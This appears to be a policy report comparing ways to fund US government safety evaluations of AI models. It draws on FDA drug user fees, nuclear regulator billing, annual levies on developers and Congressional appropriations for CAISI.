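Kaitin (1997) found that the fees shortened FDA's review but had little effect on the total time from the start of clinical studies to the market, because the trials took as long as before. Review was a modest part of a process that can take ten years. For an AI model released a few weeks after training, even a short review would be a much larger part of the schedule.

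### Deadlines and drug safety

American Action Forum mentions a worry that deadlines could cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when the hardest questions are often still open. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs of this by comparing new drugs that FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and those drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including market withdrawals and new "black box" warnings, the strongest kind on a drug's label.

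FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a longer study in 2012. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons.

The cause is also debatable. Reviewers may have rushed to finish, or difficult drugs may both take all the available time and be riskier. If the second explanation is right, abolishing the deadlines would not solve the problem. But the bunching is good evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide, and it would be surprising if they never affected how carefully reviewers decide.

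Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the harm from fees and deadlines against the benefit of getting drugs sooner. They estimated that earlier access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost 56,000 years of life to side effects of drugs that came through the fee system and were later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the benefit was about 2.5 to 5.5 times the harm.

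They also estimate that consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion and manufacturers gained $7 billion to $11 billion. Each dollar of fees returned between $8.60 and $13 to the manufacturers, which helps explain why the industry keeps agreeing to pay.

The comparison of lives is rough. FDA would presumably have approved some of the withdrawn drugs without the fees, so the 56,000 years probably include harm that the fees did not cause, but they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The estimated benefits depend on how much of the faster review is credited to the fees, and two of Philipson's co-authors had also worked on the study that put this share at two-thirds. ASPE itself notes that the estimates are old and the drug market has changed a great deal.

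Even if the estimates are right, they would not apply to open-weight AI models. The FDA can limit the harm from a hasty approval by taking the drug off the market, but published weights can't be recalled.

### Does FDA serve the companies that pay it?

The fees have critics in both parties, including Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his adviser Calley Means, who has called them evidence of industry corruption. Gaffney also quotes Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy founded, as saying that fees introduce "potential conflicts of interest" into FDA's work.

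The way the fees are negotiated is the most convincing part of the case against them. FDA negotiates with trade groups in private and consults patients and consumers separately. The law calls for monthly meetings with patient and consumer groups, but FDA held only six during more than a year of talks before the 2022 renewal, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Yale researchers, described in *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025). In the latest round it held seven. At the last one, which was scheduled for half an hour, FDA confirmed that the negotiations had ended, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026).

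Negotiations to renew the fees cover much more than the price of a review. Mitchell and colleagues (2022), whose study ASPE also summarises, examined the changes to FDA policy and the law that came with the renewals. These included faster review routes, more meetings with companies about trial design, and guidance on how companies may share scientific articles and economic information about their drugs. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that FDA's dependence on the fees and the industry's required place in the negotiations may give the industry an advantage. Patients also wanted some of these changes, so the changes alone don't prove that companies got them by paying.

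At FDA's public meeting in July 2025, patient advocate Kaylin Bower raised the case of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. Two patients had died after treatment, and their deaths appeared to be linked to the therapy. Some of FDA's reviewers had wanted to reject it, but a senior official, Peter Marks, reportedly overruled them. Bower worried that provisions connected to the fee law had lowered the standard of evidence. Her worry is reasonable as it applies to accelerated approval, but nothing in the account connects Marks's decision to the fees.

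FDA's defenders reply that companies are buying a faster decision, not approval. A company pays the application fee before it knows the result and does not get the money back if FDA rejects the application. FDA hires its own staff and assigns them to general areas of work instead of particular applications, and a reviewer's salary may come from both fees and taxes. The goals set a date for the decision and leave the outcome to FDA.

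The annual fee barely weakens this defence, even though companies pay it only for approved products. FDA sets a revenue target first and divides it among the products, so more approvals bring it almost no extra money. With companies already paying for 2,815 products, one more approval slightly lowers the fee per product the next year and leaves the target unchanged. Any surplus collected in the meantime goes into the reserve, which has an upper limit.

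So a reviewer has little financial reason to approve a particular drug. The agency as a whole is in a weaker position, because every five years it must reach a new agreement with the companies that pay for most of its drug reviewers. FDA would find it hard to insist on something that all the companies strongly opposed. The Yale researchers, who regard the fees as essential, suggest including public representatives in the talks and publishing replies to comments on the draft agreement. They admit this could slow the negotiations, but point out that private talks have also run late.

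### What happened in the 2025 staff cuts

On 1 April 2025 FDA began laying off about 3,500 people, roughly 18% of its staff the year before. The cuts spared reviewers but removed many of their support staff, such as policy specialists who trained reviewers and kept decisions consistent. Former officials told Gaffney that about half of the agency's fee negotiators had left. A government-wide restriction limited FDA to one hire for every four people who left.

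Because of a hiring limit, companies were paying for capacity that FDA wasn't allowed to build, or at least could not build quickly. In the 2025 financial year, FDA collected $98 million more in drug fees than it spent, and its total unspent balance rose to $414 million. For 2026, it expected to collect $170 million more than it would spend.

In February 2026, industry negotiators asked why spending on salaries had gone up in a year of staff cuts, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII*. That spending had risen by almost 6%, from $918 million to $972 million. Higher pay per employee may explain much of the rise, since FDA's average staff cost had gone up by 5% the year before. The industry also wanted a funding formula that reflected FDA's "realistic ability to hire staff", according to Gingery's *PDUFA VIII* (2026).

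The cuts also renewed concern about the trigger. Gaffney warned in April 2025 that FDA could "sleepwalk" into breaking its conditions, because many of the people who watched these numbers had lost their jobs. The president's budget for 2026 then asked Congress to cut FDA's public money by 11.4%. FDA has so far continued to collect fees and set new rates. But if public funding fell too far, the rule meant to protect it could take away the private funding too. Gaffney suggests a grace period in which FDA or Congress could fix a shortfall before companies got their money back.

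Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said in July 2025 that he would like lower fees, mainly to help small companies, inventors and academics, but that a programme that works well came first. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million at the time. It rose to $4.68 million a few months later and has since fallen to $4.60 million. FDA had predicted that its growing reserve would force it to reduce fees for 2027, so the small drop probably has more to do with unspent money than with Makary's wish.

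### The renewal due in 2027

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026, FDA published a proposed agreement for the following five years, which both PhRMA and BIO support. Eglovitch's August article, *PDUFA VIII* (2026), reports that the main review deadlines would stay the same.

Under the proposal, which responds to the staff cuts, FDA would set aside enough money to return the drug programme to its 2025 staffing level, with adjustments for people who had been dismissed. FDA could use the money only to hire and keep staff for drug review, but the proposal would not exempt the agency from another hiring freeze.

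The deadlines would become a little more flexible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new meeting after a factory inspection, at which a company could explain how it was fixing any problems. FDA could then extend the deadline once, by three months, which would often be better for both sides than a rejection and a second application. Outside assessors would also study why FDA rejects applications in the first round and why it misses some deadlines.

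Other proposed changes would use the fees for industrial policy as well as to pay reviewers, by favouring American companies and research. A company would pay half the application fee if it had run at least one early trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. Only firms based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver. Companies that had avoided the application fee because their drug treated a rare disease would pay half the fee when they first sought approval for a more common disease. Congress would have to write these changes into law, because the commitment letter does not cover them.

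At FDA's public meeting in September, officials defended the proposal's "America First" principles, according to RAPS's *Graham*. The comment period ended on 16 October, and the final agreement is due in Congress by 15 January 2027. If Congress does not renew the law before 1 October 2027, FDA will lose its power to collect new drug fees. Its reserve rules are designed to leave it with enough money for 10 to 14 weeks.

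## What fees could AI developers be charged, and who pays for free or foreign models?

An $84 million agency that evaluated 40 models a year would cost $2.1 million per model, or about $343,000 counting only the $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations. Large American AI companies could afford either amount. But they publish only a few of the large open-weight models, and most of the rest come from Chinese developers, who could refuse to pay. So fees could raise enough money, but companies whose models the agency was not testing would have to pay much of it.

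### Four ways to charge

The table compares four designs, and all but the hourly charge use the $84 million budget. The hourly rate comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| Design | What developers would pay | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per model | $2.1 million for each of 40 models | Fewer releases, bundled releases, or keeping weights private |
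| Annual levy | $14 million from each of six companies, or about 0.4% of their AI spending | Staying below the threshold |
| Charge per hour worked | About $324,000 per evaluation | Well-prepared submissions, but also slow reviews |
| Pooled industry fund | The same total, by any of these formulas | Less dependence of an evaluator on one company |

A charge per model is easy to understand, and a developer would know the price before it began training. But the agency's income would vary with the number of releases. If developers released 30 models instead of 40, a fee of $2.1 million per model would raise $63 million, leaving the agency $21 million short with the same staff to pay.

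Fees would also give developers a reason to publish less often. Moonshot released five large models in the year counted earlier, for which it would have owed $10.5 million. It could have saved $6.3 million by combining its improvements into two releases. Users would have waited longer for improvements, and evaluators would have had fewer but larger changes to test, which might suit them.

A related problem is how to charge for models released together. Google published four sizes of Gemma 4 on the same day and would owe $8.4 million if the law charged for each one. If the law charged once per family, Google would owe $2.1 million, and every developer would try to define its families as broadly as possible. The US Food and Drug Administration charges half price for an application without clinical data, and an AI agency could charge less for an update than for a new base model. But someone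 would have to decide which updates were minor before they were evaluated, and could easily have classed Kimi K3.1 Pro as minor.

A charge per model does the most harm if the mandate covers only open weights, because a developer can then avoid the fee by keeping its weights on its own servers. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so it would have to sell 210 billion output tokens to bring in enough revenue to cover a $2.1 million fee. Once the weights are released, other companies can sell access to the same model for less. Charging closed models the same fee would remove this incentive to stay closed, although a closed developer would still find it easier to recover the fee.

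### An annual levy on large developers

Under an annual levy, every company above some size pays each year whether or not it releases anything. New York has adopted one in its RAISE Act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment's text, from the New York State Senate, bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the costs of administering the law.

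The act calls for "pro rata shares", but its payment section does not say what the shares should be proportional to. The state office that will collect the money mainly receives reports from developers and does not test models, so the sums should be much smaller than an evaluator would need. Even so, New York's law is the closest American precedent for making AI developers pay for their own regulation.

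Six companies signed up to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. If they shared $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million, a small expense for any of them. For a company just inside the July FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $10 billion of AI spending over three years, $14 million would be 0.42% of average annual AI spending.

Equal shares would be unfair if the levy covered smaller firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends that the government consider developers with at least $100 million in total compute spending. For a developer at that threshold, an equal share of $14 million would be 14% of its compute spending. Charging every developer the same percentage would be fairer. At 0.42%, a developer that spent $1 billion a year would owe $4.2 million.

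Congress would also have to decide whether to base the fee on revenue or spending. Revenue is easier to check, but some well-funded developers have none. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on a draft bill, cites Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion but could escape the draft's heavier duties because it has no sales. A fee based on spending would cover such a company, but accountants can argue over what counts as AI research, and a private company abroad may publish no figures. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) can cover developers without revenue because it applies to developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

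A levy doesn't discourage a company from publishing another model, since the extra release adds no fee, but it also gives the company no reason to avoid submitting trivial variants. Congress could combine the two charges in the proportions drug companies pay, with 20% from applications and 80% from annual fees. Developers would then pay $420,000 for each of 40 models, and each of the six companies would also pay $11.2 million a year.

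### The nuclear regulator's hourly rate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors and bills applicants for the hours its staff work on their cases. By law, it must recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from a list of excluded activities. It works out its hourly rate by dividing the cost of its staff, support and overheads by the hours that staff spend directly on regulation:

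$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours) ≈ $337 an hour

Six people working for four weeks put in 960 hours, so an AI evaluation at this rate would cost about $324,000. Forty evaluations would raise $12.9 million, which is close to the budget for monitoring and evaluation but leaves $71 million uncovered for building tests, writing standards and everything else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's service fees also fall short of its budget, and it makes up the difference with annual fees. It expected $188.2 million from service fees in 2026 and $630.6 million from annual fees, including $5.55 million from each operating power reactor. Annual fees therefore bring in 77% of its fee income, close to the drug agency's 80%. That two agencies with different histories both rely mainly on annual fees is a good reason to expect that an AI agency would too.

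Under hourly billing, a developer that sends working weights and complete documentation pays less, because the evaluators finish sooner. But a slow agency earns more than a quick one, and applicants can't predict the bill. Under a 2025 presidential order, the commission is now setting fixed caps on these charges. Applicants will "know in advance the maximum fees they could face", according to the commission's announcement in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

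Caps would be awkward for an AI evaluator. If a model did surprisingly well on biology questions, the team would need many more hours and might reach the cap just as the work became important. Money from an annual levy could cover the overrun.

The hourly rate also goes up when staff leave, because the same overheads are spread over fewer hours of work. The commission raised its rate from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because it expected to have 121 fewer staff working directly on regulation. Departures would affect a small AI office more. If it had four evaluation teams and lost one, developers would pay a higher hourly rate and wait longer for evaluations.

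### What a small developer could afford

The cost of training a model gives a sense of proportion. A modern Nvidia chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. With the same assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour as before, the computing for three models would have cost roughly this much:

| Model | Training operations | Computing cost | $343,000 as a share | $2.1 million as a share |
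|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 5 × 10²³ | $1.4 million | 25% | 150% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $16 million | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $180 million | 0.2% | 1% |

These costs leave out salaries and failed experiments, so the fees would be smaller shares of the developers' full budgets. Still, a $2.1 million fee is more than the computing cost of Soofi S, the small German-English model. It would pay six researchers for a year at $350,000 each, which is what a technical employee costs CAISI. Few university groups could give up that much money for one publication. For a start-up that retrains someone else's model, even a $343,000 fee could be many times the cost of the retraining.

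The usual solution is to waive the fee. New York's law exempts colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. The nuclear regulator exempts non-profit educational institutions and gives small companies a discount on annual fees. Taxpayers, not its other licensees, cover the difference, which in 2026 is $13.7 million for the educational exemption and $10.4 million for the small-company discount.

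Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which includes staff pay but not overheads, and public money covers the rest. The same 960-hour AI evaluation would cost a start-up about $148,000 at that rate.

Fee waivers need their own funding. In The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024), Erika Lietzan, who studied fee programmes for a federal advisory body, warns that staff at an agency funded entirely by fees may have little incentive to administer waivers, even socially useful ones. Each waiver would take staff time and reduce the agency's income. An appropriation that replaced each lost fee would solve this.

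The rules would also need to prevent large companies from using small ones to claim the waiver. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act includes a developer's affiliates when measuring its spending, which is a sensible precaution. Models that qualify for a fee waiver should still be tested, because a model from a university can be as dangerous as one from a company.

### What Congress would have to authorise

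*Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* (Saturno, 2022) explains that a federal agency can't charge a fee without authority from Congress. A general law, the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, lets agencies set charges by regulation for things of value they provide, but only when the company charged receives a special benefit. Permission to publish a model would probably qualify, since the law covers licences, permits and certificates. A test with no pass mark, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would be harder to present as a benefit to the developer that had to take it.

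A bigger drawback of the 1952 law for CAISI is that the fees go to the Treasury. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires this unless Congress has specifically let an agency keep the money. Billing developers under the 1952 law would therefore give CAISI nothing extra to spend on evaluators.

So Congress would need to write a specific law, as it did for drugs. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) lists what such a law should specify: the fee or a formula for it, who gets a waiver, the penalties for not paying, limits on what the agency can spend the money on, and whether the power to charge expires.

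Congress can also choose how freely the agency may spend the fees it collects. According to GAO's *Observations on Agency Spending Authorities*, testimony from Congress's auditors, drug fees need approval in each year's spending law, but the National Park Service can spend its fees without further action by Congress. Yearly approval gives Congress regular oversight. The park service's arrangement would be safer for an evaluator with a queue of models, because the agency could keep spending its fees when a budget is late. The Administrative Conference suggests that Congress could preserve some control by letting the agency keep such fees only for a limited period.

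The House of Representatives might treat a levy on American companies to pay for tests of Chinese models as a tax rather than a fee. It counts a charge as a fee only if the payers have a reasonable connection to the agency or programme that gets the money. Tax measures go to a different committee and have to start in the House. The Hawley-Blumenthal and MONITOR bills are Senate bills, so if senators added such a levy to either, the House could send that bill back to them. Saturno also notes that a fee can fall on companies an agency regulates, so the objection would be weaker if the agency tested the payers' own closed models as well.

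According to The Regulatory Review, it is also unsettled how far Congress can constitutionally let an agency raise money for its own use, especially if the agency can keep the money indefinitely and has wide discretion over its programmes. The Supreme Court recently upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's unusual funding arrangement, but that was not a user fee. A law with a fixed fee formula and an expiry date would be easier to defend than one that let the agency charge whatever it thought it needed.

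### When the model is free

A drug company can afford a $4.6 million application fee because approval lets it sell the drug, often with years of protection from competitors. But when a developer pays for the evaluation of an open-weight model, any cloud company can then sell access to the model without sharing the cost. The Administrative Conference recommends that fees not be out of proportion to the government's costs or the benefits payers receive, but some open-weight developers receive almost no direct benefit.

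Companies that release free models often make money from them indirectly. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Alibaba rents out servers, and Moonshot sells access to its own models before and after it publishes the weights. It makes more sense to base fees on the size of the company than on the price of the model. Under a levy on AI spending, Nvidia would pay even though anyone can download Nemotron, and a university would owe little or nothing.

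Some of the benefit also goes to people with no connection to the developer. When CAISI finds that a model can attack company networks, companies with networks benefit most. The nuclear regulator recognises this kind of benefit in its budget by excluding $14.4 million of general homeland security work from the costs it recovers through fees. Testing open-weight models for biological and cyber risks would easily fit a similar exclusion, with taxpayers paying for the tests and fees covering the rest.

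### When the developer is abroad

If the mix of countries matched the past year's large releases, about 30 of the 40 covered models would be Chinese. If their developers paid nothing, the developers of the other ten would have to cover the $84 million, at $8.4 million per model. If only American developers paid, the total would be split across about eight models, at $10.5 million each. Few developers would publish weights at that price, so the number of models bringing in fees would fall further.

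Congress could write a law that applied to DeepSeek, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer already includes companies operating in foreign commerce. Collecting the money would be harder. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's power comes from controlling access to the market, because a company that doesn't comply can't sell its drug. The FDA can also have border officials detain foreign products. No comparable control exists for AI, and open weights are the hardest to block because an American can download them from a server anywhere.

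The administration's 2027 budget includes a new $71 million registration fee on foreign food facilities, according to The National Law Review. That fee could work because the food has to pass through a port. Among AI developers, Alibaba and Mistral have business in the United States that they would not want to lose, but a developer with few American customers could ignore a fee.

Charging foreign developers might also defeat the purpose of the mandate. A Chinese laboratory already has reasons to be wary of giving its unreleased weights to the US government, and a $2.1 million fee would add another. Mistral might have to pay similar fees to the US, the UK and the EU for much the same tests.

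Evaluating foreign models without charge would be fairly cheap. Thirty models at $343,000 each come to $10.3 million a year, or about $7 million at the direct cost of roughly $240,000 estimated earlier. American developers could reasonably complain if they had to pay for evaluations while Chinese rivals got theirs free. Waiving the per-model charge for everyone and finding the money elsewhere would be simpler. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the Act, a House draft, has CAISI overseeing assessments of systems from the United States and its competitors. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the draft authorises $100 million a year for the office, so its sponsors were apparently prepared to use public money for this.

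### Charging hosts, cloud companies or importers

Some American businesses handle foreign models and would be much easier to bill than the developers.

Hugging Face is the obvious distributor to charge, and it could hold back a model's files until the agency had finished its tests. But it lets people download most models free, and it doesn't control what Moonshot trains. If a charge led it to drop foreign models, users could turn to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs, or to file-sharing networks, which Mistral used to publish its first model. The US government would then know even less about who was using which model.

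The case for charging cloud companies is stronger, because they earn money when customers run free models on their machines. A 1% charge on sales of access to open-weight models would raise the $10.3 million if those sales totaled about $1 billion a year. The companies are also large, keep records, and can't easily move abroad.

However, the charge would not apply to people who run a model on their own computers, probably including the more careful attackers. It would also slightly raise the price of open models relative to closed ones. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models, and either might decide that a rival's free model was no longer worth offering. A small hosting firm would need the same accounting systems as Amazon, even though its bill would be much smaller.

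Congress could instead treat the first American company to offer a foreign model commercially as the model's importer, much as food law makes importers check their foreign suppliers. But that company would pay $343,000 and its competitors could then use the model without paying, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to go first. The government could make later users repay part of the cost, but it would need a register of every business that used the model.

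An importer also can't submit a model before its developer publishes it. Charges on hosts and cloud companies could raise money for evaluators but wouldn't get them the weights any earlier either.

### An agency with six paymasters

Drug companies pay annual fees on more than 2,800 products, so the drug agency loses little if one company stops paying. An AI agency funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its budget, or $14 million, if one of them won an exemption or gave up AI research. That is enough for 40 technical staff. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and splitting the budget among five would raise each share to $16.8 million.

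Companies that fund an agency have influence over it even when there are many of them. In the current talks on drug fees, the government wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials overseas. By April 2026, the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Six AI companies would agree on a common position much more easily than hundreds of drug companies do.

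The AI Now Institute accepts that fees give the drug agency enough resources for its reviews but thinks they make the agency answerable to the industry. Like the Yale researchers, it objects to how closely the agency negotiates with companies over the fees. It overstates the agency's dependence when it describes reviewers whose pay comes from a particular applicant, since the agency pools its fees. But its concern about the negotiations is well founded, and would be more serious if fewer companies paid.

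Open-weight models create a conflict of interest that drug review does not have. Of the six Accord companies, only Meta and Nvidia published any of the year's 31 large open-weight models, with one each. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose customers when a good free one appears. They would be paying for reviews of their competitors' models, and might prefer those reviews to be slow. Drug fees worked because companies paid in return for faster reviews, and that bargain could fail here. Meta and Nvidia would have some reason to want prompt reviews, but only for a few models a year.

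### Ways to keep the payers at a distance

The simplest protection is to set fees without negotiating them with the companies that pay. The law requires the nuclear regulator to recover its budget under a formula, and the regulator sets the fees each year through a rule open to public comment. Reactor owners can object, but the regulator doesn't need their agreement. The Administrative Conference recommends the same public procedure for any new fee, unless Congress decides otherwise.

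Companies can still lobby Congress to change a statutory formula. Advanced-reactor developers, for example, got their reduced hourly rate through a 2024 law. But lobbying Congress is more visible than talking privately with the agency, and an AI company might find it harder to publicly defend a cut in its own levy.

Anthropic suggests funding evaluators with either government money or a common industry fund, so that they don't depend financially on any one developer. Its framework is mainly about private evaluators, though the company would like a government agency to be able to do the work eventually and perhaps replace them. Anthropic's support for a common fund matters somewhat because it would presumably be one of the largest contributors. But such a fund protects evaluators only from pressure by individual companies. If the contributors controlled it, they could still agree to keep it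 small.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. They prefer this to direct government testing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The White House's removal of CAISI's director after four days suggests that their concern is justified.

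Opt-in fees would not suit a mandate, though. A company that expected a bad report could stay out, and the companies that joined would pay for a system that also benefited those that didn't. Foreign developers would have little reason to join. Congress could keep the clearinghouse but make the fee compulsory for large developers in the United States.

Neutral assignment is the most useful part of the proposal. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A single government evaluator mostly avoids this problem because developers can't choose another. It could still assign its teams at random, after excluding anyone with a conflict of interest, so that no company could request an easy reviewer.

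None of this would stop evaluators from hoping for a job in the industry. The AI Now Institute cites Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the drug agency. It also notes that evaluators may have to rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own AI products need oversight. An agency that also charged these companies fees would depend on them for both income and servers. Using the Energy Department's supercomputers or buying its own machines would at least end its reliance on rented servers.

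## How well would public budgets pay for evaluation?

The US government could easily afford to test every covered model, but Congress has given CAISI only $10 million a year. Forty evaluations, at a direct cost of about $240,000 each, would leave almost none of that for building tests. Public money is still the most practical way to test the Chinese models that make up most large open-weight releases. But public funding does not protect evaluators from politicians. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, although no AI company was paying for them.

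### How the money reaches CAISI

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that sets up the programme and permits spending up to a stated amount, and then an appropriation, which provides the money. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, so an agency authorised to spend $100 million may get a small part of that.

No law yet sets out CAISI's duties, but it has received appropriations for three years through its parent agency, NIST. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains that NIST's funding comes from the yearly spending act for commerce, justice and science. CAISI's share comes out of NIST's main research account. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement that accompanied the 2026 act set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work but a maximum of $10 million for CAISI.

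| Source | Type | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending act | Appropriation | Up to $10 million | Continued by a stopgap law |
| Technology Modernization Fund | Loan | $5 million | Covered 2025 and 2026 |
| President's 2027 budget | Request | $27 million | Not granted so far |
| House committee's 2027 spending bill | Proposed appropriation | Up to $15 million | No final agreement |
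| AI Security and Innovation Act | Authorisation | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee |
| Great American AI Act | Authorisation | $100 million | Draft, never introduced |

The loan, from a fund that pays for better government technology, was worth $10 million over two years, which is why IFP puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $15 million. That period ended on 30 September, so CAISI has presumably gone back to about $10 million a year. Losing a third of its budget might explain why none of its teams was hiring at the end of that month.

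### What happened to the $27 million request

The president's request would have added $16 million to a base of $11 million. NIST planned to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million on research and publishing evaluations.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) responded in May by proposing up to $15 million for CAISI. That is up to 50% more than the 2026 appropriation, but the increase would only replace the loan. NIST would also have to spend part of the $15 million on a grant programme for the security and location of AI chips, which would leave CAISI less for testing. In the same document, the committee tells NIST to study the security risks of open-source models and publish voluntary guidance within 180 days, but provides no separate funding for the work.

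Members of both parties have said CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A month earlier, the House Science Committee had unanimously passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law.

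That bill authorises only $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's explanation was that it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a funding ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Both explanations are plausible. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, and that cap would have limited how CAISI could use any extra money.

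The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, keeps the $100 million figure. Transformer reports that the draft's limits on state AI laws went too far for most Democrats, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Even if it passed, the appropriators would have to add $85 million to the $15 million they offered in May.

### Britain's longer budgets

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer. Its £66 million a year is close to the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need. Because Britain has a smaller budget, IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match UK AISI as a share of government spending.

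British funding is also easier to plan around, because the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. The 2025 spending review covers day-to-day spending until spring 2029. An institute that knows roughly what its department will have in 2028 can offer a researcher a long contract or sign a three-year lease on computers. CAISI's managers, by contrast, do not yet know their budget for the financial year that began in October.

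Ministers can change the plans set in a spending review, though. Parliament still approves spending every year, and the department that houses UK AISI is being broken up. A minister in the new, larger business department could move some of the institute's money to another priority without the public vote that a cut would usually need in Congress.

Congress can also provide money for longer than a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft of next year's spending bill, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it spend $102 million of that until September 2028. The agency is in the same department as CAISI, and a similar clause for CAISI would be much easier to pass than a new funding system.

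### Why taxpayers should pay for much of the testing

Most of the benefit of a good evaluation goes to people who will never use the model. If evaluators find that a model can break into hospital networks, and the developer fixes the problem or withholds the weights, every hospital is safer. No one could charge each hospital separately for this protection, because it would be protected whether or not it paid. Economists call this a public good, and governments usually pay for public goods with taxes.

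An $84 million agency would cost each American about 25 cents a year. If a serious AI-assisted attack would do $10 billion of damage, the agency would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.84 percentage points. Nobody knows whether evaluation would do that, and it could do so only if a bad result led someone to delay or change a release. But the required reduction is small enough that the budget looks like a reasonable bet.

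Some of the value of evaluation also comes from publishing the results. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) points to CAISI's findings on security holes in DeepSeek's models. American businesses could use such findings when choosing a model, but a developer has little reason to pay for a report that might drive customers away.

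Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a broader case in an April letter to House appropriators, arguing that NIST's long record as an impartial standards body makes it well suited to AI testing, and that better measurement would help American companies as well as protect the public. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, a software trade association and AI safety groups. None of the leading AI laboratories signed. The letter is evidence that companies that buy AI want this work done, but the signatories did not explain why taxpayers, rather than the laboratories, should pay for it.

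A better reason for public funding is that the evaluator doesn't need developers' agreement to keep its budget. The FDA has to negotiate its fees with drug companies every five years. CAISI doesn't, so it can publish a harsh report about a company without worrying that the company will ask for lower fees at the next negotiation.

Public money can also pay for evaluations of models whose developers will not or cannot pay. CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot without charging the companies, and it didn't need their permission because anyone could download the models. Testing Chinese models is one of the easiest parts of CAISI's work to defend in Congress, and the 2027 budget request explicitly mentions it. A university's small model could go through the same process without a fee waiver.

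Public funding would make taxpayers pay for a problem that rich companies create and could easily afford to deal with, and free testing would not discourage trivial variants. These are strong reasons to charge Meta and Nvidia something, but weak reasons to charge for the roughly 30 covered models a year that would come from China, because their developers could decline to pay.

### Shutdowns and stopgaps

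Congress is supposed to pass twelve spending bills before the financial year starts on 1 October, but it rarely does. The 2026 financial year began with a 43-day shutdown, and in late December 2025 the agencies covered by nine of the twelve bills were still on temporary funding, according to The Washington Times (2025). NIST was one of those agencies. Lawmakers announced their agreement on its budget in January, more than three months into the financial year.

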